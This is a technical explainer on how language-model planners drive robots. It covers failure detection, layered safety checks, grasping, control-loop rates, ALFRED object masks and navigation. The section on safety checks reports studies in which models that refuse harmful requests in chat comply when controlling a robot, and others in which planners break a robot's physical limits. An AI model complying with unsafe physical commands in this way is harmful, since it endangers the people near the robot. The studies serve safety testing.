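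They argue that describing the scene in the prompt often isn't enough, because the description may leave out what matters for action, such as whether a visible object is within the arm's reach or whether the robot has the key to a door. Another weakness is that the mathematics behind the product treats the instruction as independent of the state of the room, even though someone who asks for help with a spill has revealed that there is one. Any such information about the room has to reach the grounding function through a camera or another sensor.

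### Noticing that a step has failed

An affordance score predicts, before the arm moves, how likely a skill is to succeed. SayCan adds each skill it runs to the list of completed steps, whether or not the skill worked. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high score.

This matters more as plans get longer. If each step succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, ten steps all succeed with probability

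$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

If the robot notices every failure and tries once more, each step succeeds with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, and the whole plan with probability

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.90.$$

A retry therefore adds 55 percentage points without improving the skill itself. SayCan's results suggest the example is realistic. In the mock kitchen, SayCan planned 73% of the long instructions correctly and completed 47%, so about 64% of the correct plans worked. Fetching or moving two objects takes eight skills in SayCan's format, and if each skill succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all eight succeed is $0.95^8$, or about 66%.

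The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that a second attempt is independent of the first, that the robot detects every failure, and that a failed attempt leaves the situation no worse. If the robot detects only half the failures, a step succeeds with probability 0.945 and the plan with probability 0.57. The probabilities are the same if the robot detects every failure but half of them have a cause that a retry cannot change, such as a block that is too heavy. A failed attempt can also make the situation worse, for example when the robot drops a glass.

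Dependence between steps can also make a plan succeed more often than multiplying the step success rates would suggest. If a badly adjusted camera makes every step fail on one day in ten, and every step succeeds on the other days, each step succeeds 90% of the time on average, and so does the whole ten-step plan. Retrying doesn't help, because the second attempt uses the same camera. When failures have a common cause, multiplying step rates is a poor guide to a robot's performance, and repairing the cause is more useful than another attempt.

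Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, tested what happens when the language model receives reports on its actions. The reports were ordinary sentences in the prompt, such as whether the last action succeeded and which objects were visible. The model needed no further training. In SayCan's kitchen, the team ran 120 trials, including some in which people deliberately made skills fail:

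| System | Success over all trials |
|---|---|
| SayCan | 30.8% |
| With reports of success or failure | 48.7% |
| With those reports and a list of visible objects | 60.4% |

When people interfered, SayCan succeeded in 12.5% of the simple handling tasks and in none of the drawer tasks or the tasks that combined moving and handling. Full feedback raised success to 33% on simple handling, 44% on drawer tasks and 75% on the combined tasks. Feedback also helped without interference, for instance raising success on simple handling from 50% to 75%, because skills also fail on their own.

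The two kinds of report help with different problems. In another test, a real arm stacked blocks and sorted items on a table, with random errors added to its movements. Without feedback during the task, it succeeded 20% of the time. Updating the object list after each step raised this to 45%, reporting success or failure raised it to 40%, and doing both raised it to 90%. A failure report lets the planner repeat a pick that slipped, while an updated object list includes things that were hidden at the start. Each task was run only ten times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large.

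Text can also include the reason an action failed, which a SayCan score does not. When the team asked for two blocks in a bowl but made the purple one too heavy to lift, the first attempt failed. After the hint "the purple block is too heavy", the model proposed finding a lighter one. But a person supplied that hint, as well as the object lists in the kitchen. In the kitchen, success reports came from a trained image classifier, which sometimes wrongly reported failure, causing the robot to repeat a finished step, or wrongly reported success, so that the plan continued as if the step had worked. Huang and colleagues also found that the planner sometimes ignored correct feedback and named objects that weren't there.

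Newer models can watch the robot themselves. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, is a vision-language model that plans tasks and calls separate controllers to carry them out. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it detects slips, spills and misalignments from live video, whereas the previous version used still images. In one test, it had to assign each video frame to one of five levels of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete, and was right 57.4% of the time. In another, it had to find the frame in which an important event occurred, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

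The first figure is well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five levels, but it would be a weak basis for deciding when to move on. Still, a planner mostly has to detect whether a step is finished, so mistaking 45% complete for 35% does little harm. The second test is closer to that task. An error of one second is usually acceptable for deciding when to start the next step, but it could overfill a cup.

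### Dividing the safety checks

A robot may be able to hand hot coffee to a small child, and the action could pass every check described so far. Preventing it requires knowledge of the action's likely consequences. A language-model planner has much of this knowledge, since people write a great deal about burns and children, but it usually lacks timely information about force. It may receive a camera image every second or so, while the robot must respond in a small fraction of that time if a hand is caught between the gripper and a shelf.

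A controller can respond that fast. It can cap the torque at each joint, limit the speed near people and stop when a force sensor exceeds a threshold. Speed limits are particularly effective because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed leaves a quarter of the energy. These limits require no understanding of the task, so they can't prevent a harmful task that the arm can do within them, such as gently handing over the coffee.

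*Inspect Robots* (2026) describes software for testing language models on robots, with both kinds of check. A guard clips each command to the arm's operating limits, whatever the command is for. The models can also refuse unsafe instructions. When researchers gave such instructions to six models, four refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. The guard alone would not have prevented the mutilation, because it only keeps the arm within its limits.

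Refusals aren't a dependable safeguard, however. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that language models that refuse requests in conversation no longer refuse them when controlling a robot. To find out whether a planner will refuse, a developer therefore has to test it with the robot's commands available.

The contract between planner and controller can also include safety conditions. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes how planning can turn safety requirements into preconditions, ordering rules, authorization checks and duties that remain at the end of a task, such as turning off the stove. In Lu and colleagues' simulated kitchen, a plan that left the stove on broke no precondition, so only a separate rule could catch it. If the robot can't tell whether a safety condition holds, the survey recommends looking from a better angle, trying a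 small, limited action, or asking someone.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well models can make such judgements. The second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), draws its scenarios from US hospital injury reports and from limits on what particular robots can do. Some of these limits come from industrial safety standards, including one on power and force for robots that work beside people. The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical constraints.

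GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the best models of September 2025, identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. Judging how an action would change the risk was harder, and the top score was 74%. All the model families scored lower still on video.

The images tested something closer to the start condition of a skill. A model might be told that the robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two, and then have to point to the objects it can safely lift. The models broke the stated constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases, with the most errors on constraints about the type and shape of the gripper. In one example, a robot with a simple clamp had to hold an object where it would not rotate and fall, and all three leading models chose an unsafe place. So the planners of 2025 were good at identifying what hurts people but much worse at identifying what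 a given robot body can safely do. More reasoning before the answer helped, as did training on examples of reasoning about such constraints.

More reasoning also takes time, which is a problem if a person is approaching. In the videos, the models had to identify the last moment a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers more than a metre in that time. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) explains why camera-based monitoring is difficult even without a deadline. To tell whether a robot is clear of a person, touching them or about to hit them, the monitor has to combine the robot's shape, the camera's viewpoint, the room's layout and the direction everything is moving.

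The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests a planner that is in charge of a controller. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the controller, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Testing possibility and safety together is sensible because an arm that tries to lift a box that is too heavy may drop it on someone. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored higher than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. In their tests, it halted a humanoid robot when a person was close and resumed work only when the area was clear.

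In that arrangement the language model decides when to stop and lower-level software stops the robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes similar layers for an earlier generation, from reasoning about the meaning of an action down to collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and describes the feature that stops work when people enter the area as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A robot that works near people therefore still needs a protective stop that does not depend on the language model.

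## What a controller must do to grab a cup

After a planner calls "grab cup" and the checks pass, the robot still has to find the cup, reach it and lift it. The roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoid robots in 2025. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he called putting the steps of making tea in order "the easy part" compared with picking up the teapot and filling it.

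The classical approach divides the work into stages, each of which passes its result to the next.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails | Calculated or learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cup | image, the word "cup" | the cup's pixels | wrong object, or none | learned |
| Locate it | pixels, distances, camera calibration | points in the robot's coordinates | cup appears displaced | distances often learned, conversion calculated |
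| Choose a grasp | those points | gripper pose and opening | unstable or unreachable grasp | either, now mostly learned |
| Solve inverse kinematics | gripper pose | joint angles | no solution | calculated |
| Plan a path | joint angles, shapes of obstacles | timed joint positions | no path in time, or a collision with something missing from the model | calculated |
| Follow the path | path, measured joint angles | motor torques | arm lags or overshoots | calculated, with constants that an engineer tunes |
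| Close the gripper | opening and force | finger movement | crushed cup or loose grip | either |
| Notice contact and slip | finger positions, forces, vibrations | a contact or slip signal | missed slip or false alarm | contact by a threshold, slip often learned |
| Confirm the lift | finger opening, weight, new image | yes or no | empty gripper counts as success | either |

In *TiPToP*, Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind mostly from existing parts. A camera on the arm's wrist takes one pair of photographs. Google's vision-language model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 draws boxes around the objects and turns the instruction into a goal. Other pretrained networks mark each object's pixels, estimate distances and propose grasps. Conventional software then plans the whole movement, and the arm carries it out without any new pictures from the camera.

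In 173 trials, the team traced 55 failures to particular stages. Bad grasps caused 31, wrong estimates of an object's shape caused 13, the vision-language model's mistakes caused 6, and the planning software's failure to find a plan in time caused 5. Recognizing the objects was therefore a fairly small part of the problem.

### Locating the cup

A camera measures where the cup is relative to the camera, but the arm needs its position relative to the robot's base. For a camera on the wrist, the conversion is

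$$p_{\text{robot}} = T_{\text{hand}}\,T_{\text{camera}}\,p_{\text{camera}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{camera}}$ is a point on the cup as the camera measures it, $T_{\text{camera}}$ is the camera's pose relative to the hand, and $T_{\text{hand}}$ is the hand's pose relative to the base, which follows from the joint angles. To calibrate $T_{\text{camera}}$, the robot typically photographs a known object from many postures, and software finds the camera pose that best fits all the pictures. If someone later knocks the camera, the software keeps using the old value.

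Suppose the knock tilts the camera by one degree and the cup is one metre away. The software then misplaces the cup by

$$1000\ \text{mm} \times \tan 1^\circ \approx 17\ \text{mm}.$$

A derivation in *RoboCulture* (2025) shows that the possible error from a mistake in the camera's angle grows in proportion to distance, while a mistake in its position adds a fixed amount. At 20 cm, a one-degree mistake in angle would shift the cup's estimated position by only 3.5 mm, which is one reason to put a camera on the wrist. The calibration method in *3D Hand-Eye Calibration for Collaborative Robot Arm* (2025) had average errors of 0.39 degrees and 1.29 mm, which together could misplace a cup a metre away by about 8 mm.

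Whether 17 mm matters depends on the gripper and the object. A gripper that opens to 85 mm leaves 2.5 mm on either side of an 80 mm mug, so one finger would probably hit the mug. A gripper that opens to 140 mm leaves 30 mm on either side. But Burde, Burget and Sattler (2026) simulated nine grippers in *Benchmarking the Effects of Object Pose Estimation and Reconstruction on Robotic Grasping* and found that wide ones were more likely to let the object slip, while narrow ones often collided with it.

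They also took grasps that work when the object's pose is known exactly and repeated them with poses estimated from images. With the better of two estimation programs, 89.9% of the grasps succeeded, and with the other, 59.4% did. Errors in the object's position predicted failure far better than errors in its rotation, but a rotated camera is still harmful because it produces a position error.

Other experiments suggest how much error a grasp tolerates. *Human Universal Grasping* (2026) reports a simulation that replayed human grasps with a shift of 2 cm along each of three axes. Success fell from about 90% to roughly half that for medium and large objects, and to below 20% for small ones. Qiu, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization*, had a simulated arm grasp upright mugs by the handle, using planned movements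 with random position errors. Success was 90% when the errors had a standard deviation of 20 mm, 82% at 25 mm and 63% at 30 mm. Picking and placing LEGO bricks tolerates much less error. In *Eye-in-Finger* (2025), success dropped sharply once the calibration error exceeded 0.8 mm.

Calibration matters less when the controller uses new camera images during the approach. The LEGO robot used a camera in its finger to correct its movement and succeeded every time with errors of up to 2 mm. *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that corrects the arm using the measured difference between the gripper's position and the target's, so errors common to both measurements cancel.

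### Choosing a grasp that the arm can reach

A grasp generator receives the three-dimensional points and proposes gripper poses, usually with a score for each. A high score doesn't guarantee that a particular arm can reach the pose. In *GraspBench*, Basit, Poudel and Shafique (2026) tested six generators on four simulated robots, with 540 scenarios per generator. In each scenario, the software chose the highest-ranked grasp that the arm could reach, planned a path, closed the gripper and tried to lift the object.

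The best generator succeeded in 73.1% of scenarios, but its rate ranged from 85% on one robot to 52% on another. The two robots had the same gripper but different camera positions and controllers, so reach may not explain the whole difference. The generator succeeded only 38% of the time on a drinking glass. The simulation treated the glass as opaque, so transparency was not the cause. One program averaged more than 7,000 proposals per scenario but succeeded in only 44% of scenarios.

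Basit and colleagues' software solves inverse kinematics by starting from one posture and repeatedly adjusting the joints to reduce the remaining error. It accepts a solution within 20 mm of the target position, so this step can add as much error as the tilted camera does.

To plan the arm's path, Shen and colleagues grow two branching sets of random postures, one from the arm's current posture and one from the target, until the two connect. The path depends on the shapes the software has for nearby objects. By default, the researchers wrap each object in the tightest shape without hollows, which would fill in the space between a mug and its handle.

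Clutter makes both calculations harder. On a real arm, the generator in *GraspGen-X* (2026) succeeded with 85.7% of isolated objects and 71.4% of objects on a crowded shelf, where collisions and the arm's limits ruled out most proposed grasps.

### Closing the gripper and keeping hold

A two-fingered gripper usually holds a cup by friction. The cup doesn't slip at a contact as long as

$$f_t \le \mu f_n,$$

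where $f_n$ is the force pressing the finger against the cup, $f_t$ is the force along the surface and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. To hold up a weight $W$, the two fingers must therefore press with a combined force of at least $W/\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.5, an empty 350-gram mug needs about 7 newtons, and the same mug with 250 ml of water needs about 12.

The robot often doesn't know an object's weight or friction. *FORTE* (2025) describes a procedure that needs neither. The fingers close until they detect contact, press with only 0.25 newtons and start lifting at 5 mm a second. Whenever the object slips, they tighten. This is gentle but slow, since lifting the object 5 cm takes ten seconds.

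At normal speeds, the controller has to respond to slip quickly. In *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping*, Ayral, Aloui and Grossard (2026) detect slip from vibrations in the fingers about 20 milliseconds after it starts. They calculate that a hand could respond in about 30 milliseconds, but theirs took 100 to 400. An unsupported object falls 1.2 cm in 50 milliseconds, 4.9 cm in 100 and 78 cm in 400. Friction slows most real slips, but 400 milliseconds could easily be too long.

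*SlipSense* (2026) reports a faster hand, which reached its peak force about 50 milliseconds after detecting a slip. People pulled on objects in 100 trials, and the hand detected every slip and kept hold of the object 95 times. In the other five trials, the tightening fingers pushed out a cable that lay near the edge of a sensor.

After the lift, the robot still has to check that it is holding something. Even the best policy in Qiu and colleagues' simulation closed on nothing in about 6% of attempts. The robot can detect an empty grasp from the finger opening, the load on the wrist or a new camera image. Studies also define a successful lift differently. Qiu and colleagues required the robot to lift the mug 10 cm by its handle, while Basit and colleagues counted some grasps of the glass by its rim as successes, though a rim grasp might not suit the next step in a plan.

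### Why control runs in nested loops

Suppose someone bumps the table and the cup slides at 20 cm a second. If the system takes two seconds to compute a movement, the cup has moved 40 cm by the time the arm starts. With a delay of 5 milliseconds, the cup moves only 1 mm, which hardly matters for most grasps.

Delay matters even more during contact. If a finger closes at 50 mm a second on a stiff mug that pushes back with 10 newtons for each millimetre of squeeze, the force rises by 2.5 newtons in 5 milliseconds. In 67 milliseconds, one cycle of a controller that runs 15 times a second, it rises by 33 newtons. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra may help with reasoning and replanning but are not established substitutes for reliable low-level control.

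A large network can't run a thousand times a second, and for most of its decisions it doesn't need to, because the cup usually stays where it is. Engineers therefore nest the loops. A slow loop sets a target and a faster one keeps moving the arm towards it until the next target arrives. In *Tune to Learn* (2026), a learned policy sends target joint angles $q_{\text{des}}$ 50 times a second. Between two targets, a conventional controller calculates the motor torques 20 times:

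$$\tau = K_p(q_{\text{des}} - q) - K_d\,\dot q + \tau_{\text{ff}}.$$

The measured joint angles are $q$, their speeds are $\dot q$, and $\tau_{\text{ff}}$ is a torque calculated in advance, for instance to counter a known load. $K_p$ acts like the stiffness of a spring. The arm lags behind its path if $K_p$ is too low, and pushes hard against anything in an unexpected place if it is too high. Existing controllers didn't follow the path closely enough for Shen and colleagues, so they had to write their own, which kept the end effector within 5 mm of the path. Below the joint controller, a still faster loop regulates the electric current in each motor.

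Rates vary with the hardware and the size of the network. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* describes an arm that accepts commands and reports joint positions, speeds and torques 1,000 times a second. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the policy produces 25 actions a second and the arm runs at 125 cycles a second, so the software divides each action into five smaller steps. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists rates for several systems that pair a slow model with a faster one, including Helix, a controller from the robot company Figure.

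| Loop | Cycles per second | Distance the cup slides in one cycle | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-second decision | 0.5 | 40 cm | the example above |
| Vision-language model in Helix | 7–9 | 22–29 mm | *Towards Agentic Robots* |
| Learned policy for mug handles | 12 | 17 mm | Qiu and colleagues |
| Learned policy sending joint targets | 50 | 4 mm | *Tune to Learn* |
| Joint controller, industrial arm | 125 | 1.6 mm | *Differentiate-and-Inject* |
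| Faster network in Helix | 200 | 1 mm | *Towards Agentic Robots* |
| Torque controller, research arm | 1,000 | 0.2 mm | Franka Robotics |

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second provides a new position only every 33 milliseconds, during which the cup slides nearly 7 mm, so the lower rows don't mean that a robot can track a sliding cup to within a millimetre. The fastest loops are useful mainly for joint angles and forces, which sensors measure much more often.

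### What the word "grab" leaves open

The command "Grab cup" doesn't specify the direction of approach, the width of the grip, the force or whether the cup is full. A planner could supply the details that depend on the purpose of the task or on general knowledge about cups.

The purpose narrows down where to hold the object, and therefore the direction of approach. *GraspMolmo* (Deshpande, Deng and Ray, 2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model on 379,000 synthetic examples to choose a grasp that suits the instruction. Given "pour me some tea", the model chooses the teapot's handle instead of its body. On complex real-world tasks it chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 35% for the next best method. The instruction doesn't specify which suitable grasps are within the arm's reach, so the geometric stages still have to check. The planner may be able to supply a typical mug width, usually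 about 8 cm, but measuring the actual mug is better.

Choosing a grip force is partly a matter of general knowledge. In *DeliGrasp* (2024), a language model estimates an object's likely mass, stiffness and friction, and chooses the gripper opening and how much to tighten after a slip. In *Exp-Force*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash estimate the necessary force directly from one photograph. They called a force appropriate if it held the object for a minute without being far above the minimum. Without examples, the model chose an appropriate force in 63% of grasps and too much in 34%. For a champagne glass that needed 1 newton, it estimated as much as 7.

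The errors came largely from a physical calculation that didn't suit the gripper. The models tended to guess a friction coefficient and divide the weight by it, but the robot's soft fingers bent around objects and held them better than the formula predicts. With seven of the robot's previous grasps in the prompt, the share of appropriate choices rose to 87%. Collecting all the examples took about an hour of robot operation. In this small case, domain data helped a general model considerably without fine-tuning, although a person centred each object under the gripper, so the model chose only the force.

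A photograph can't show whether an opaque cup is full. The planner might have this information because the robot has just filled the cup, or because someone asked for "my coffee". Otherwise the robot has to start lifting and measure the weight. How full the cup is affects the movement as well as the grip. If the arm accelerates an 8 cm wide cup sideways at 2 metres per second squared, the liquid eventually settles about 8 mm above its resting level at one edge, and it can splash higher before that. Adding "Keep it level and move slowly" to the planner's instruction would help.

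### Calculated and learned control compared

A learned policy can replace most of the stages with a single network that receives images and joint readings and outputs the next few movements. Shen and colleagues compared their staged system with a version of π0.5 trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. The company Physical Intelligence made π0.5 by training a vision-language model to output robot actions. An outside team ran the trials in 15 of the 28 scenes.

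| Tasks | Staged system | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pick-and-place | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| With distracting objects | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Requiring interpretation, such as "largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

Much of the gap comes from understanding the instruction and ordering the steps. On simple tasks, the learned policy did slightly better. It could try again after a failed grasp, so it put red cubes on a plate in all five attempts, while the staged system succeeded once. The policy also put a simulated banana in a bin nine times out of ten. The staged system never did, because it models objects with simplified shapes that misrepresent curved ones. But the staged system's calculated movements were efficient in free space. It put crackers on a tray in 15 seconds, including 7 for perception and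 planning, while the policy took 32.

The staged system used no robot demonstrations, and the team didn't fine-tune the vision-language model. But the model only identified objects and goals, and a separate network trained on grasping data proposed the grasps. Training on data from the test environment still gave learned policies an advantage. On a separate set of nine simulated tasks, the best policies trained on data from the same simulators averaged 60%, compared with 46% for the staged system and 14% for this version of π0.5.

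Robots can pick up rigid objects very reliably when engineers control the setting. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, estimate from interviews that warehouse picking robots succeed more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory, *A Cross-view Fusion Framework for Robust 6-DoF Grasp Pose Estimation* (2026) reports 96% success at clearing 12 new objects from a table. *GraspGen* (2025) reports 81.3% across a mix of isolated objects, tables, baskets and shelves. The objects and settings differ too much for these figures to rank the methods.

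When the position estimate is poor, a policy that keeps using visual feedback as the arm moves can do better than a planned movement. Qiu and colleagues trained one by trial and error in simulation, where it grasped 93% of upright mugs by the handle. On a real arm, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. But another learned policy, trained on demonstrations from the planned method, succeeded only 36% of the time with the upright mugs. The successful policy kept some of the calculated stages, relying on an estimate of the mug's pose and sending its movements to an inverse-kinematics controller.

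Sustained contact is difficult for both approaches. An error of less than a millimetre in a calculated path can press a plug against the rim of a socket, and the gripper often blocks the camera's view at that moment. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026), Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations for each of five such tasks and tested it 40 times on each. They then changed the training to emphasize small corrections and added readings from a force sensor on the wrist.

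| Task | π0.5 | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a plug | 30% | 57.5% |
| Insert a USB connector | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Push a button until it locks | 12.5% | 75% |
| Erase a board | 100% | 90% |
| Insert a key | 15% | 60% |
| Average | 39% | 66% |

Changing the training alone raised the average to 56%. Two earlier methods of adding force readings hardly helped, with averages of 40.5% and 37.5%. So the policy struggled partly because it lacked a sense of touch and partly because it had learned large movements better than tiny ones.

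Physical Intelligence has shown a robot using a key with cameras alone, which surprised Holson. Images from a camera near the fingers can show rubber and objects deforming, and a network can infer something about force from that. But Rivière and Denain put the average reliability of the company's attempts at Holson's challenges at around 52%, and they found no demonstration with a different lock. Cameras alone can evidently be enough for some contact tasks, though not yet reliably.

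Learning has a clearer advantage with cloth. A shirt has no fixed shape from which to calculate a grasp, and every touch changes its shape. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots successfully folded T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75%. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%.

The results for liquids are more mixed. *CogACT2* (2026) reports that pretraining on robot actions raised a policy's success at grasping the handle from 80% to 93.3% in tasks that involved pouring water and tea. Rivière and Denain describe a humanoid that watered plants but spilled water on the floor and poured it on the leaves. In *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026), π0.5 alone rarely managed to pour water from one cup into another, because it often missed the handle, held it insecurely or tilted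 the cup badly. A separate stage that chose a grasp on the handle gave the policy a more reliable starting position for the pour.

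## Navigation and picking out objects in images

Before a robot can plan how to grasp a cup, some part of the system has to find the cup in the camera image, and the robot may first have to cross a room or two to see it. In January 2022, Huang and colleagues gave navigation and "interaction mask prediction" as examples of work that would probably need domain data and fine-tuning. Interaction masks are part of the ALFRED benchmark.

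### Marking pixels in ALFRED

*ALFRED* (2019), by Mohit Shridhar and colleagues, introduced a benchmark of about 25,000 instructions in ordinary English for tasks in simulated homes, such as putting a heated apple on the counter. The agent receives images from its own viewpoint. It can move and turn in fixed steps, pick up, put down, open, close or slice objects, and switch them on and off. To act on an object, it must also submit a mask of that object's pixels. The simulator finds the object that best matches the mask and performs the action on it, without simulating a hand.

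A text-only model can't produce this mask. GPT-3 could work out that the next step was to pick up the cup, but the positions of the cup's pixels depend on where the agent is standing, and a text prompt doesn't include them. The word "cup" also doesn't specify which of three cups on a table the agent should take. Even networks that received images performed poorly on the benchmark at first. Shridhar and colleagues' own trained network completed fewer than 5% of the tasks, while people completed 91%.

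Developers responded by training object-marking networks on the simulator's images. The simulator can generate the correct mask for every object in every frame, so large amounts of training data are easy to produce. But better masks alone were not enough. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) describes an early system that took its masks from a pretrained network, Mask R-CNN, and did only modestly better than Shridhar and colleagues' network.

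### Planners on top of trained perception

The systems that did better on ALFRED split the work into modules. Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021), in *FILM*, used four:

1. Small language models classify the instruction as one of seven task types and fill in the objects. A "clean and place" task becomes a fixed list of steps: pick up the object, put it in the sink, turn the tap on and off, pick the object up again and put it where it belongs.
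2. After every movement, trained networks estimate the distance to each pixel and mark the objects. The program adds the results to a floor map with cells 5 cm wide.
3. If the object isn't on the map yet, another trained network guesses where it might be from the furniture found so far. It makes a new guess every 25 steps.
4. Conventional path-finding code moves the agent to the object, or to the guessed location, and issues the action.

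FILM completed 24.5% of tasks in rooms that were not in its training data, compared with 16.3% for the best earlier system of its kind. To find the weak points, Min and colleagues replaced the output of some modules with correct answers from the simulator.

| What the simulator supplied | Success in unfamiliar validation rooms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.1% |
| Object masks | 29.4% |
| Distances | 30.7% |
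| Masks and distances | 55.1% |
| Masks, distances and the meaning of the instruction | 62.5% |

Correct masks alone add 9 points and correct distances alone add 11, but together they add 35. The map needs both because a perfectly masked cup at the wrong distance still ends up in the wrong cell. Correct language adds only another 7 points.

In unfamiliar rooms, 26% of failures occurred because the agent never found the object. In another 16%, the object was in a closed cupboard or drawer, where FILM couldn't search. Misread instructions accounted for 25%. The team attributed each failure to the earliest module that went wrong, which tends to inflate the language module's share.

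*LLM-Planner*, by Song, Wu and colleagues, replaced the trained planner in a similar system, HLSM, with GPT-3. For each task, the program chose nine example plans from a set of 100 to include in the prompt. If an action failed or a step took too long, the program sent GPT-3 a list of the objects detected so far and asked for a new plan. In one episode, the agent had failed to find a cup but had detected a cabinet, and the new plan was to look inside it.

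With step-by-step instructions, this system completed 16.4% of the test tasks in unfamiliar rooms. When the team retrained HLSM's original planner on the same 100 examples, it completed less than 1%. GPT-3 could therefore plan with under 0.5% of ALFRED's 21,023 training examples. *AtomTree* (2026) describes a more recent planner, based on DeepSeek-V3, that needs even less data. It does no training on ALFRED and uses a few examples in the prompt only to set the output format.

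But Song and colleagues kept HLSM's perception and navigation modules, which its developers had trained in the simulator, and these modules caused most of the failures. On validation tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the system succeeded 15% of the time. A perfect planner would have raised this to 24%. A perfect controller, with correct masks, a correct map and the ability to teleport to its destination, raised it to 47%. These results fit the 2022 judgement well, since planning needed very little domain data, while perception and navigation had plenty and were still weaker.

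### Finding objects without training on the house

The object-marking networks in these systems recognize only the categories in their training data, while an open-vocabulary model accepts any phrase. OpenAI trained CLIP, an early open-vocabulary model, on images and their captions to score how well text fits a picture.

Shah, Osiński and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP in *LM-Nav* on 100 photographs from an outdoor robot, with 30 possible landmarks such as "manhole cover". One of CLIP's three best guesses was right for 87% of the images, compared with 7% for a standard detector with a fixed list of categories. The detector was at a disadvantage because many of the landmarks weren't on its list. But it also missed stop signs and traffic lights, which were on the list, probably because the robot's images looked different from the detector's training photographs.

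CLIP matches a phrase to a whole image, so it doesn't produce a mask. Current systems usually get one in two steps. A vision-language model returns a point or box for a phrase such as "the cup by the sink", and a general segmentation network, such as Meta's Segment Anything, turns that into a mask. The staged grasping system of Shen and colleagues works in roughly this way. Its users collected no masks from the test scenes, though Google DeepMind had already tuned the system's vision-language model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, for robotics.

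General models vary a lot at this. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) tested several on ALFRED images without tuning them:

| Model | Recognizing the task's goal | Grounding objects | Detecting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 38% | 2% |

The models are about equally good at recognizing the goal, so the differences in the other columns probably come from how much each developer trained its model to output coordinates. Training on one simulator can also help in another. A model fine-tuned on ALFRED scored 58% at detecting objects in a different simulated home, compared with 21% for OpenAI's o3. However, o3 was better at grounding, scoring 35% to the fine-tuned model's 27%.

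The 2022 judgement no longer holds in its original form for interaction masks. A robot's user can get a usable mask of an ordinary object without images from the house or fine-tuning. But the errors of the 2025 models in the table show that precise localization still depended on what the developer had trained for.

### What "walk to kitchen" involves

To carry out "walk to kitchen", a robot has to choose where to go, keep track of where it is, and get there without hitting anything.

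Choosing where to go is the part of navigation that depends on language. Given an instruction such as "take the second door on the left," the robot must work out which opening is meant and whether it has already passed the first door.

Keeping track of position is mostly a matter of measurement. A robot can estimate its position by counting wheel turns, but small errors accumulate. If its estimated heading is wrong by 2 degrees, then after 10 metres it will be off to one side by

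$$10\ \text{m} \times \tan 2^\circ \approx 35\ \text{cm}.$$

A robot 50 cm wide has only 15 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway, so it would hit the frame if its position estimate were off by more than that to either side. Robots correct such errors by comparing new camera images or laser distance measurements with a map, which they can build as they go. This method, called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), needs no language. Collision avoidance requires the robot's dimensions and its distances to nearby surfaces, and it has to run much faster than route planning.

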